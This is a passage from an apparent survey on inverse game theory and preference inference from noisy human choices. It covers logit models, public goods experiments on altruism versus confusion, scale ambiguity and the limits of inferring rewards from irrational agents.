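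Computation is another obstacle. According to *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022), Kuleshov and Schrijvers introduced the term "inverse game theory" in 2015 and studied how to compute utilities from correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a device such as a traffic light privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody can gain by disobeying. Kuleshov and Schrijvers proved that the problem is NP-hard unless the game has a special structure, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

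Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, had earlier found a way to predict play without first settling on one set of payoffs. They used regret, the amount a player could gain on average by replacing some of her actions with others. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe each player's utility as a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights.
2. Keep only those predictions under which players would have no more regret than in the observed play, whatever the weights are.
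3. Of these predictions, choose the one with the greatest entropy, as in the maximum entropy model of taxi routes.

The observed play always passes the test in the second step, so the players need not be in equilibrium. The test covers every possible set of weights, including the true ones. The third step gives the prediction with the smallest worst-case error, measured by the logarithm of the probability the prediction assigns to what people do.

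Waugh and colleagues can also predict play in a new game with the same features, but only by assuming that players with little regret in the old game will also have little in the new one. Their method is better suited to predicting behaviour than to learning what people want, because many different payoffs are compatible with the same play.

### Why a noisy follower is easier to learn about

An observer who takes part in the game can learn more than one who only watches. Wu and colleagues studied Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. For instance, an online shop sets prices and customers decide whether to buy. The leader's strategy can be mixed, as when a guard watches one entrance 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent. The leader tries different strategies to learn the follower's payoffs.

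They give this example of what a strict follower would hide:

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | Leader 100, follower 0.9 | Leader 0.9, follower 1 |
| Leader plays bottom | Leader −99, follower 0.9 | Leader 1.1, follower 1 |

A strict follower always plays B. The leader never learns how much worse A is for the follower, but doesn't need to, because bottom is better against B. A follower who uses the logit rule with λ = 7.6, a value that Wu and colleagues take from experiments with people, plays A 32 percent of the time. The leader then loses about 31 on average by playing bottom and gains about 32 by playing top. The follower's mistakes make it much more important for the leader to know the follower's payoffs, but they also let the leader infer the difference between them. Dividing the log odds of choosing B over A by λ gives this difference, which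 is 0.1.

In general, suppose the leader has *m* actions and the follower has *n*. Wu and colleagues proved that *m* well-chosen strategies are enough to recover everything about the follower's payoffs that affects his behaviour, if the leader can see his exact probabilities. The simplest choice is for the leader to play each of her actions once with certainty:

1. She plays her first action and observes the follower's probabilities.
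2. The log odds give the differences in utility between his *n* actions, which are *n* − 1 numbers.
3. She repeats this for each of her other actions, which gives *m*(*n* − 1) numbers in all.

The follower has *mn* payoffs, but adding the same amount to all his payoffs for one of the leader's actions never changes what he does. The leader therefore needs only the *m*(*n* − 1) payoff differences.

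In practice, the leader has to estimate the probabilities from single choices. For typical levels of noise, the number of choices she needs to observe grows roughly as *mn* log(*mn*)/ε², where ε is the error she will tolerate. Halving the error takes about four times as many observations. Earlier methods for strict followers can need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game, because a strict follower changes his action only when the leader's strategy crosses certain boundaries, and she has to search for them.

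These results have conditions. The follower must see the leader's strategy and respond by the logit rule, and the leader must be free to try strategies that may cost her a lot. She must also know λ. If she assumes 7.6 and the true value is 4, every difference in payoffs comes out at about half its real size. (*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) takes up the problem of recovering payoffs and sensitivity together.)

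Too little noise also makes the follower's payoffs hard to learn. Wu and colleagues cite experiments that estimate people's λ at between 4 and 16 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. At λ = 16, a follower takes an action worse by 0.5 about once in 3,000 choices, so the leader would need thousands of observations to measure the difference. This suggests that a moderate amount of noise of a known form is best for learning.

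Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, reached a related result for a platform that recommends actions to several players, such as routes to drivers. If players always switch to their best action, the platform cannot tell some payoffs apart, whatever it recommends. If they may switch to any action that is at least as good for them as the recommended one, the platform can recover each player's payoffs up to their scale and to shifts that do not affect choices. It uses only which actions players might take, not how often they take them, so it doesn't have to know the sensitivity. These players reveal more because their choices vary, but unlike players who follow the logit rule, they never choose an action worse than the recommended one.

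### When both players are noisy

Wu and colleagues' follower does not have to guess what the leader will do. When two players move at the same time and both are noisy, the observer can still use log odds, but each player's expected utilities now depend on how the other behaves. For the seeker at λ = 1, the equation is

ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.39 × (attic prize) − 0.61 × (cellar prize)

The true prizes of 4 and 1 dollars satisfy this equation, but so do prizes of 5.56 and 2 dollars. A longer record of the same game would make the percentages more precise but would not add a second equation. To work out both prizes, the observer would have to see the seeker play against someone who hides differently, or already know one of the prizes.

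Liao, Zhu and colleagues (*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, 2026) worked out when such equations have a unique solution in zero-sum games, where one player gains exactly what the other loses. In these games, both players' behaviour provides evidence about the same table of payoffs. If one player has *m* actions and the other has *n*, there are *m* + *n* − 2 equations. With five actions each, there are 8 equations for 25 unknown payoffs.

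To reduce the number of unknowns, Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the weights are unique if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights. The observer first estimates how often each player takes each action, then puts these frequencies into the equations and finds the weights by least squares. If the weights are not unique, a version of the algorithm returns all the payoffs that could explain the data. They also extend the method to games with many steps.

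The method is restricted to zero-sum games, which excludes most situations where social preferences matter. In the ultimatum game, a refusal costs both players money, and two people who dislike inequality share an interest in avoiding it. The method also assumes that the level of noise is known.

Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, do not specify the noise. For any candidate payoffs, they calculate how much each player could have gained by changing only her own action, and add up these amounts. They look for the payoffs that make the total smallest. This extends the idea of minimising lost utility to games.

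The approach requires finding only each player's best reply to what the others did, which is much easier than solving the game again for every candidate. As in the single-person version, the observer must fix the scale in advance, and the result gives no probabilities. Feik and colleagues proved that a small total implies accurate predictions, but only for games that meet certain conditions, which among other things ensure a single equilibrium. They also point out that a model can predict perfectly and still have the wrong parameters.

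The method was tested on a simulated market in which 20 firms choose how much to sell in seven places. It stayed accurate when noise was added to the observed quantities, while a standard method based on exact equilibrium conditions gave degenerate estimates.

### Are people's beliefs correct?

Wu, Liao, Feik and their colleagues all tested their methods on players they had simulated. Such tests can confirm the mathematics and show how much data a method needs, but they cannot show whether people have the beliefs that an equilibrium requires. That requires studies of people, such as those by Bellemare and colleagues and by Ficici and Pfeffer.

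Assumptions about players' beliefs can matter as much as assumptions about noise. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) considers players who do not form correct expectations but respond, by the logit rule, to the other player's last action. Over many rounds, the frequencies of their actions settle to a unique pattern. The paper tests this model on invented games and on simulated traffic at junctions without signals.

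In the hiding game at λ = 1, players of this kind search the attic 59 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent in the quantal response equilibrium, and hide there 46 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent. The prizes and the sensitivity are the same in both cases. An observer who knew that the cellar prize was 1 dollar, but wrongly assumed that the players' beliefs about each other were correct, would estimate the attic prize at about 2 dollars instead of 4.

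When Ficici and Pfeffer let the proposers in their Colored Trails model have wrong beliefs about the responders, the predictions hardly improved, but the beliefs the model learned were far from correct. Judging by the responders' own answers, about 67 percent of them were of a type that cared strongly about its own gain, and the rest were of a type that cared much less. About three quarters of the proposers behaved as if only 49 percent of responders were of the first type, and the rest behaved as if 97 percent were.

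These errors largely cancel out, since the average belief, weighted by group size, is about 62 percent, close to the true figure. This may be why the model with correct beliefs predicted average behaviour almost as well, even though the two models ranked some offers differently in particular games. The belief figures come from a single representative training run, and the weak improvement in fit suggests that the data do not determine them precisely. Assuming correct beliefs seems good enough for predicting what a group of proposers will do in this game, but it is riskier for inferring what one proposer wants, because that proposer's beliefs may be far from the average.

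## Telling a preference from a mistake

An observer can avoid the problem of beliefs by studying a game in which a player's best choice does not depend on what the others do. A public goods game played once can be like this, because each token a player gives has the same effect however much the others give. But the observer still has to decide whether a player who gave wanted to help the others or made a mistake.

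Raising the return on the common pot does not separate these explanations, because it changes two things at once. It increases the benefit to others, which should matter to an altruist, and it lowers the cost of giving, which makes mistakes cheaper and therefore more common under the logit rule. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) varied the benefit and the cost independently. Each of 32 American students divided 25 tokens in ten situations. A token was worth 5 cents if she kept it. If she gave it away, she got back 2 or 4 cents, so giving cost her 3 cents or 1, and every other member of her group received between 2 and 12 cents. Nobody learned what the others had done, and a die roll picked the one decision that counted, which left little room for reciprocity.

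### Testing the four combinations

Goeree and colleagues combined linear altruism with the logit rule. If *b* is the weight on other people's money, each token a player gives changes her utility by

*b* × (number of others) × (benefit to each) − (cost to her)

They estimated *b* at 0.10, so a typical participant would pay up to 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. Their error parameter, 1/λ, was 19 cents. The table compares the average gifts with three predictions. The selfish prediction uses the sensitivity that fits best when *b* is 0, and the other two use *b* = 0.10.

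| Cost per token | Others in group | Benefit to each | Average gift | Selfish, noisy | Altruistic, noisy | Altruistic, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 1 | 6 cents | 7.7 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 3 cents | 3 | 2 cents | 4.9 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 3 cents | 3 | 6 cents | 10.5 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 1 cent | 1 | 2 cents | 6.7 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 0 |
| 1 cent | 1 | 4 cents | 12.4 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 0 |
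| 1 cent | 1 | 6 cents | 11.7 | 11.0 | 11.3 | 0 |
| 1 cent | 1 | 12 cents | 14.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 25 |
| 1 cent | 3 | 2 cents | 10.7 | 11.0 | 11.3 | 0 |
| 1 cent | 3 | 4 cents | 10.6 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 25 |
| 1 cent | 3 | 6 cents | 14.3 | 11.0 | 14.8 | 25 |

A selfish player who never errs gives nothing in any row. With noise added, her gifts are about the right size but depend only on what giving costs her. In the experiment, average gifts at a cost of 1 cent ranged from 6.7 to 14.5 tokens and generally rose with the benefit to others. A noisy selfish player also cannot give more than 12.5 tokens on average, half of what she has, because the logit rule always makes a smaller gift more likely than a larger one. Two of the averages in the experiment are above this limit.

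A strict altruist gives everything or nothing, depending on whether the formula is above or below zero. Averages between 0 and 25 do not rule this out, since some people may give everything while others give nothing. But if all 32 people had given 0 or 25, the median gift could only have been 0, 12.5 or 25. The medians in the experiment ran from 5 to 17, so many people must have given part of their tokens. This is evidence of noise only if altruism is linear, because someone who cares less about others as those others get richer may deliberately give part.

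The combined model matches the averages well, except where one other person received 2 cents. It predicts individual decisions much less well. There were 26 possible gifts, so random guessing gives each a probability of 3.8 percent, and the model typically assigned the actual gift 4.2 percent. Most of the giving it predicts comes from noise. If we set *b* to 0 and keep the error parameter at 19, the predicted average falls only from 10.6 tokens to 8.4.

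### Rival forms of generosity

Some people may enjoy giving regardless of how much it helps, a motive that economists call warm glow. A model with warm glow in place of altruism also has two parameters, but it assigns the 320 decisions a probability about 7,000 times lower than the altruism model does. When Goeree and colleagues included both motives, the warm-glow term was not significant.

In an alternative Cobb–Douglas model, utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the player's own and the others' expected earnings, so altruism can depend on how much people already have. Linear altruism predicts equal gifts whether one person gets 6 cents or three people get 2 cents each, but participants gave 7.7 tokens in the first case and 4.9 in the second. Cobb–Douglas predicts 6.7 and 5.6. It also did better with 12 new participants in groups of up to 12, where linear altruism overestimated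 the effect of a larger group.

Estimating *b* separately for each person gave values from −0.50 to 0.45, and 23 of the 29 were positive. This model has a better log-likelihood, −847 against −1,011, but about half of the improvement comes from leaving out the thirty decisions of three people who never gave anything.

Fehr and Schmidt's model gave a guilt parameter of 0.05 and an envy parameter of −0.22, which again suggests altruism rather than a dislike of inequality. The envy parameter is usually positive in bargaining games. Goeree and colleagues suggest that inequality may matter more when people are clearly dividing something between them. An observer who applied the bargaining value to this game would get the direction of the effect wrong.

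### When every error looks like a gift

In the usual public goods game, the selfish choice is to give nothing, so any error by a selfish player raises her contribution. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, Reputation, and Noise in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, used this point to explain why groups whose members changed had given more than fixed groups in an earlier experiment. In their own data, players in changing groups were simply noisier, much as beginners are noisier than experienced players.

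Palfrey and Prisbrey assumed that each person has a cutoff. She contributes a token when the value of keeping it, relative to the public good, is no higher than her cutoff, and they treated departures from this rule as errors. On average, their participants were neither altruistic nor spiteful. In *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (1997), they varied each person's return on kept money across rounds, and found a small warm glow but rejected altruism as an explanation for giving.

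Goeree and colleagues (2002) reached the opposite conclusion about which motive is present, but in both sets of results noise accounts for a large part of giving. The disagreement is over the smaller remainder, where the 2002 evidence comes from how people responded to the benefit to others.

A recent experiment casts doubt on how general that response is. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, had each participant make a single decision in a group of four. Each unit in the pot returned 0.4 units to every member for some participants, and 0.8 for others. Average contributions were between 40 and 50 percent in all conditions, and doubling the return made no significant difference. With 716 participants, the experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points.

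Two of the situations in the 2002 experiment differ in exactly this way, and the average gift rose from 4.9 tokens in one to 10.6 in the other, or from 20 to 42 percent. Those students had all ten situations in front of them, so people may respond to the benefit of giving mainly when they can compare it with the benefit in another situation. Neither altruism nor logit noise easily explains the null result, since a higher return makes giving both more helpful and cheaper. How much people expected others to give did predict contributions, and this expectation was no higher when the return was higher.

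### The dispute over confusion

A player may also give because she misunderstands the game. In 1995 Andreoni, in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, made the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, had people play with computers, which cannot benefit from a gift. They concluded, in line with Andreoni, that confusion explains about half of all cooperation. (They noted one gap in the argument: a participant might give in order to save the experimenter money.)

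Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, asked 845 people to state in advance how much they would give for each amount their partners might give. Researchers usually classify people who give more when their partners give more as conditional cooperators who care about fairness. But 65 percent of the participants did this with computers as well as with humans, and only 7 percent did it with humans and gave nothing to computers.

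Confusion could also explain why contributions usually fall over repeated rounds. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) showed players in some groups only the group's contributions, and players in other groups only their own earnings. Contributions fell faster, by 1.7 percentage points per round, among those who saw only their earnings, as we would expect if players were learning that contributing lowered their earnings. If people gave less because their partners had disappointed them, contributions should have fallen faster among those who could see what their partners gave.

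In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained participants more thoroughly before they played. People still gave significantly more to humans than to computers. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to social preferences and suggest that gifts to computers may reflect social norms. In a related test described in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, telling people the best strategies for themselves and for the group did not significantly change how much they gave.

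Two critical letters followed. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that the result depends on how understanding is measured. In Wang and colleagues' second experiment, only 4 percent of participants failed a new question about how much to give if the others had given 30 units. But 74 percent failed an older question, which asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute (it does not). Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, shorter training, and that people still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues replied that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.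 Later that year, Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, argued against treating the question as a choice between two explanations.

The experiments so far suggest that both kindness and confusion are present, but they do not agree on the proportions. The observer cannot simply count confusion as noise either. According to Strømland and colleagues, some players may believe that their own choice influences what the others do in the same round. Suppose a selfish player thinks that for every token she gives, each of the others will give *r* tokens more. She expects each token to bring her

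*r* × (number of others) × (benefit from each token) − (cost to her)

This is the altruist's formula with *r* in place of *b*. Apart from the 25-token limit on giving, a selfish player with *r* = 0.10 would therefore behave like an altruist with *b* = 0.10 in all ten of Goeree and colleagues' situations, responding in the same way to the benefit and the size of the group. The ten situations rule out selfish players who err at random, but not selfish players with this false belief.

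### How noisy, or how keen?

Suppose the observer has somehow settled which motives a person has. Under the logit rule, there is still a question about their strength. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of λ and utility, and for any positive number *k*,

(λ/*k*) × (*k* × utility) = λ × utility

Multiplying every utility by *k* and dividing the sensitivity by *k* therefore leaves behaviour unchanged. The best fit to the running example's thirty answers had a product of 0.80 for money and 0.50 for envy. Suppose a second responder's answers give 1.60 and 0.50. The observer has to fix the scale by convention, and the choice of convention affects how the two women compare.

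| Convention | First responder | Second responder | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on money is 1 | λ = 0.80, envy 0.63 | λ = 1.60, envy 0.31 | The second is less noisy and less envious |
| Weight on envy is 1 | λ = 0.50, money 1.60 | λ = 0.50, money 3.20 | They are equally noisy, and the second is keener on money |

Both rows predict the same answers. Goeree and colleagues used the first convention, so they could state their error parameter in cents.

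*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (November 2025) applies another convention to zero-sum games with noisy players, where earlier methods required the observer to know the sensitivity. The payoffs are weighted sums of known features, and the observer assumes that the list of weights has a known length, usually 1. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.) The method has three steps:

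1. Estimate from the data how often each player takes each action.
2. Use least squares to find the weights multiplied by λ, which is all that behaviour reveals.
3. Divide this list by its own length to get the weights. The length itself is λ.

The answer is unique if there are enough independent equations and the players do not choose completely at random. The error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, which is the best possible rate.

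In simulations with a true λ of 0.5, the method's average error in the weights was 0.12. An observer who wrongly assumed λ to be 1 had an error of 0.50, and one who assumed 0.25 had an error of 1.04. Halving or doubling a weight vector of length 1 would produce almost exactly these two errors, so the comparison mainly confirms the arithmetic. The method's error was also slightly lower than the 0.14 of an observer who knew the true λ, but the method had been given the true length of the weights, which is information of the same kind.

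With real people, nobody knows this length. An observer who assumes the wrong one still gets the ratios between the weights right, but gets the sensitivity wrong in proportion. These estimates are good enough to predict choices in similar games. However, the observer can't tell from them whether the second responder chooses more consistently than the first or just wants money more, which would matter to someone deciding which of them should get an extra dollar.

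### Planner and reward

The scale ambiguity is fairly harmless because *k* is positive, so the order of the options stays the same. If we let *k* be −1, the formula still holds, but the person then has the opposite utility function and a negative sensitivity, so she tends to choose what she likes least.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) studies this problem in general. It divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. A choice rule is a simple planner. An observer sees only her behaviour, even if he sees what she would do in every possible situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same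 behaviour.

Consider the orderly responder, who accepts 4 and 3 dollars and refuses 2. All of these pairs produce her answers:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| She likes money and dislikes being behind | Picks the best option |
| She dislikes money and likes being behind | Picks the worst option |
| She values nothing | Always accepts 4 and 3 and refuses 2 |
| She gets 1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and 0 otherwise | Picks the option with the highest immediate reward |
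| She gets −1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and 0 otherwise | Picks the option with the lowest immediate reward |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the last three degenerate. A scientist would normally reject such explanations as contrived and choose the simplest one that fits. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and argue that this does not help:

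1. Any pair that fits contains everything needed to work out the person's behaviour. One only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A degenerate pair consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, such as "pick the highest reward". So it is close to the simplest pair possible.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function takes hardly any code. So a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.
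4. A realistic pair also has to specify how irrational the person is in each situation. So it is probably more complicated than a degenerate one.

The first three steps are a proof, provided that the programming language can express these simple operations briefly, but the fourth is a conjecture. As evidence for it, Mindermann and Armstrong mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, more so for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of what these people want has to include how much of each price is a mistake, which cannot be inferred from their behaviour alone.

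Better predictions do not help identify the right pair either, because the pairs lead to different results only when somebody acts on the reward function. A program designed to give the responder what she wants would offer her money under the first pair and take it away under the second.

### Which extra evidence helps

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and propose building a few of them into the observer so that it can still learn preferences.

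Most methods already assume something about how preferences lead to choices. The logit rule with a positive λ assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which excludes a planner who favours the options she values least. It also excludes a responder who values nothing and follows a script, because under the rule a person with no differences in utility would answer at random. But it does not exclude a reward function that rewards her for whatever she does. To exclude that, the observer also has to restrict the reward function, for instance to money and inequality.

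What the person says is another obvious source of evidence. But her words are also behaviour, and someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted could lie about it. The observer has to assume that she means what she says, which is plausible but not always safe. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. The comprehension questions in the confusion dispute have a similar weakness. Researchers classed either 4 or 74 percent of the same people as confused, depending on which question they counted.

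An observer can also test for a motive by removing it, as experimenters do when they replace human partners with computers. If everyone then stopped giving, we could attribute their earlier gifts to concern for others. But people often keep giving, so the observer needs a further assumption to explain why. Houser and Kurzban treat gifts to computers as confusion, while Wang and colleagues think they may reflect norms.

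A third option is to give people a known goal, such as points for reaching a target, and learn their planner from how they pursue it. The observer can then use this planner to interpret behaviour whose goal is unknown. This works if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both tasks.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea in 2019, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to imitate the planners of simulated people with various biases. In one version they gave the network some tasks with known rewards, and in another they started by assuming that people are nearly rational. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning. The extra assumptions make the problem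 solvable in principle, but so far a good guess about people's biases seems to work better than learning them from scratch.

### Errors that repeat

Logit noise accounts for errors that are independent of each other, but many human errors are not. Suppose a woman prefers café A to café B by 2 units of utility, but wrongly believes that A has closed, so she goes to B every day. At λ = 1, an observer who assumes logit noise expects someone with her preferences to choose B only 12 percent of the time. If the observer is deciding whether she prefers A by 2 units or B by 2 units, each visit multiplies the odds in favour of B by e², or about 7.4. After five visits the odds have grown by a factor of about 22,000, and the observer is almost certain, wrongly, that she prefers B.

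An observer who allows for false beliefs avoids this. If he starts out thinking that the two preferences are equally likely and that there is a 5 percent chance she believes A is closed, then after she has visited B many times, he still thinks there is about a 5 percent chance that she prefers A. He cannot learn more from these visits, but he knows he could settle the question by watching what she does after she sees somebody leave A with a coffee.

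In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built a model that infers a person's preferences together with her beliefs and how she discounts the future. Mindermann and Armstrong, summarising this work, say that the assumption of noisy rationality fails when people repeat suboptimal actions.

People's attitude to time matters because it is often inconsistent. A common model is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away is worth its full value divided by 1 + *d*. Suppose a woman values a good lunch at 12 and a doughnut at 6. She can walk to a doughnut shop 3 steps away, or take another road to a restaurant 5 steps away, which passes a second doughnut shop after 3 steps.

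- At the start, lunch is worth 12/6 = 2 and a doughnut 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets out for the restaurant.
- At the door of the second shop, a doughnut is worth 6 and lunch, now 2 steps away, is worth 12/3 = 4. She buys the doughnut.

An observer who assumes she is consistent but noisy sees her end up with a doughnut day after day and infers that she prefers doughnuts. If she knew her own weakness, she might take a back street that reaches the restaurant in 6 steps, since lunch would still be worth 12/7, or about 1.7, which is more than 1.5. The same observer would interpret this detour as a mistake.

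### When the observer assumes the wrong errors

An observer with the right model can learn more from this woman than from a consistent one. Her choice of road shows that lunch/6 is greater than doughnut/4, so the doughnut is worth less than two thirds as much as the lunch. Her giving in at the door shows that the doughnut is worth more than a third as much. A patient, consistent woman who went straight to the restaurant would show only that she likes the lunch better than the doughnut.

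Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan reported the same effect for a range of simulated biases in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021). An irrational person could reveal more about her reward function than a perfectly rational one if the observer modelled her bias correctly. When he treated the bias as ordinary noise, his inferences were much worse, and sometimes he would have done better to ignore her behaviour and keep his initial guess.

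How much a wrong model matters depends on what is wrong with it. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). If people follow the logit rule and the observer is wrong only about their sensitivity, he still ranks their options correctly, as the scale ambiguity implies. But if he assumes the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what actions lead to, he can infer the wrong preferences under all the standard choice rules, including strict maximisation. Both errors are likely in practice, because observers rarely know how patient people are or what they believe about the consequences of their actions.

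Small errors in the choice rule can also cause large errors in the inferred utilities. Under the logit rule with λ = 1, an acceptance rate of 99.9 percent implies a utility difference of 6.9, while a rate of 99.99 percent implies 9.2. Hardly any experiment could distinguish these rates, and the implied difference grows without limit as the rate approaches 100 percent. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023) that a tiny bias of the worst possible kind can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

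### Whether there is a utility function to find

All these methods assume that a person's choices come from some utility function, however badly she acts on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, questions this assumption. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values are incommensurable, so a person may have no fixed rate for trading one against another. It proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards.

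The responder may well have refused 2 dollars because she thought the offer was unfair. An envy parameter of 0.6 measures how strongly she acted on that thought but doesn't identify it, and a merely competitive person who made the same choices would have the same parameter. These two people might behave differently if the proposer had a good reason for keeping more.

A defender of utility functions can answer that the formula is meant to summarise choices, not explain them. A program that makes offers needs to know how likely she is to accept, whatever her reasons. This is a good answer if the program only predicts her choices, but a weaker one if it is supposed to act in her interest, because then it matters whether a refusal was a considered judgement or a mistake.

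Using agreed standards does not fully avoid the difficulty either. People's statements about what an assistant should do are also choices, and they can be confused, inconsistent or strategic. Asking for reasons and letting people revise their answers may reduce such errors, but someone still has to decide which answers to treat as errors.

An experimenter can sometimes test the claim about incommensurable values. If the responder wavers over 3 dollars because she is nearly indifferent, slightly more money should make her accept more often. With *w* = 1, *a* = 0.6 and λ = 1, raising the offer to 3.10 dollars raises the predicted acceptance rate from 65 to 69 percent. If she wavers because she cannot weigh money against fairness, the extra ten cents should make no difference. The experimenter would need roughly 1,500 answers to each offer to detect this change reliably, so the test is practical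 only with many similar people or larger increases in the offer.

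## How well the models recover known payoffs and predict new choices

A utility function can be useful even if it describes a person only roughly, and experimenters have three ways to measure its usefulness. In a recovery test, they withhold a known payoff from the model and check whether the model's estimate matches it. In a prediction test, they fit the model to some choices and check how well it predicts other choices. In an action test, a program uses the model to decide what to do, and the experimenters measure how much the program earns.

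A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The 2004 negotiation model predicts equally well with many different sets of weights, so we can't tell from its predictions which weights are right. Ficici and Pfeffer's imitating and selfish programs used the same kind of model of the other players, but only the imitating one earned more than people did. A model can also predict badly and still lead to good decisions. If a proposer underestimates every offer's chance of success by a fifth, he also underestimates his expected earnings from each offer by a fifth, so he still chooses the best one.

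### Scoring a prediction

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of choices where the person took the option the model rated most likely. The log-likelihood also reflects how much probability the model gave to each choice the person made. The table shows both scores for the thirty answers of the running example, with *w* = 1 and *a* = 0.6. The last column gives the average squared gap between the predicted and real acceptance rates.

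| Model of the responder | Hits | Log-likelihood | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit rule, λ = 1 | 23 of 30 | −15.2 | 0.002 |
| Logit rule, λ = 3 | 23 of 30 | −26.8 | 0.038 |
| Strict maximisation | 23 of 30 | minus infinity | 0.070 |
| Coin toss | 15 of 30 on average | −20.8 | 0.087 |

The first three models have the same hit rate because they all predict that she will accept 4 and 3 dollars and refuse 2. The model with λ = 3 does better than a coin flip by the squared gap but worse by log-likelihood, mainly because it gave very low probabilities to the few answers it got wrong.

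Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, rejected the hit rate for models that give probabilities and used likelihood instead. d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, accept likelihood for fitting a model but not for reporting how good it is, because the score depends on the number of observations and even a perfect prediction does not score zero. For example, a model with exactly the responder's acceptance rates would score −15.0. They recommend the squared gap for reporting.

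### Recovering a hidden payoff

Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, ran a recovery test on data that Selten and Chmura had published in 2008. Groups of eight people had played one of twelve games for 200 rounds. Each game had two players with two actions each, and therefore eight payoffs, all between 0 and 22. Noti hid one payoff at a time and estimated it from the other seven and from how often people took each action. The six methods make different assumptions about the players:

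- **Nash equilibrium:** the hidden payoff makes the player exactly indifferent between her actions.
- **Quantal response equilibrium:** she follows the logit rule, so the log odds of her choices give the difference in expected payoff.
- **Action sampling:** she looks at 12 of her opponent's past actions and picks the best reply to them.
- **Payoff sampling:** she looks at six past payoffs from each of her own actions and picks the action with the higher total.
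- **Impulse balance:** she feels a pull towards the other action whenever it would have paid more, with losses counting double, and the pulls in the two directions balance.
- **Quantal regret:** her regret is the extra amount she would have earned by repeating her best single action. The method averages all possible values of the hidden payoff, with exponentially more weight on those that imply low regret.

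The table gives their errors over all 108 groups.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81.1% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85.4% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85.0% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82.1% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 2.82 | 2.25 | 82.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 68.9% |

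All the other methods were more accurate than Nash equilibrium, and the improvement was significant for the four based on behavioural equilibria. Quantal response reduced the root mean squared error by 17 percent, and quantal regret reduced it by 32 percent. Impulse balance was the only one of the four that quantal regret significantly outperformed.

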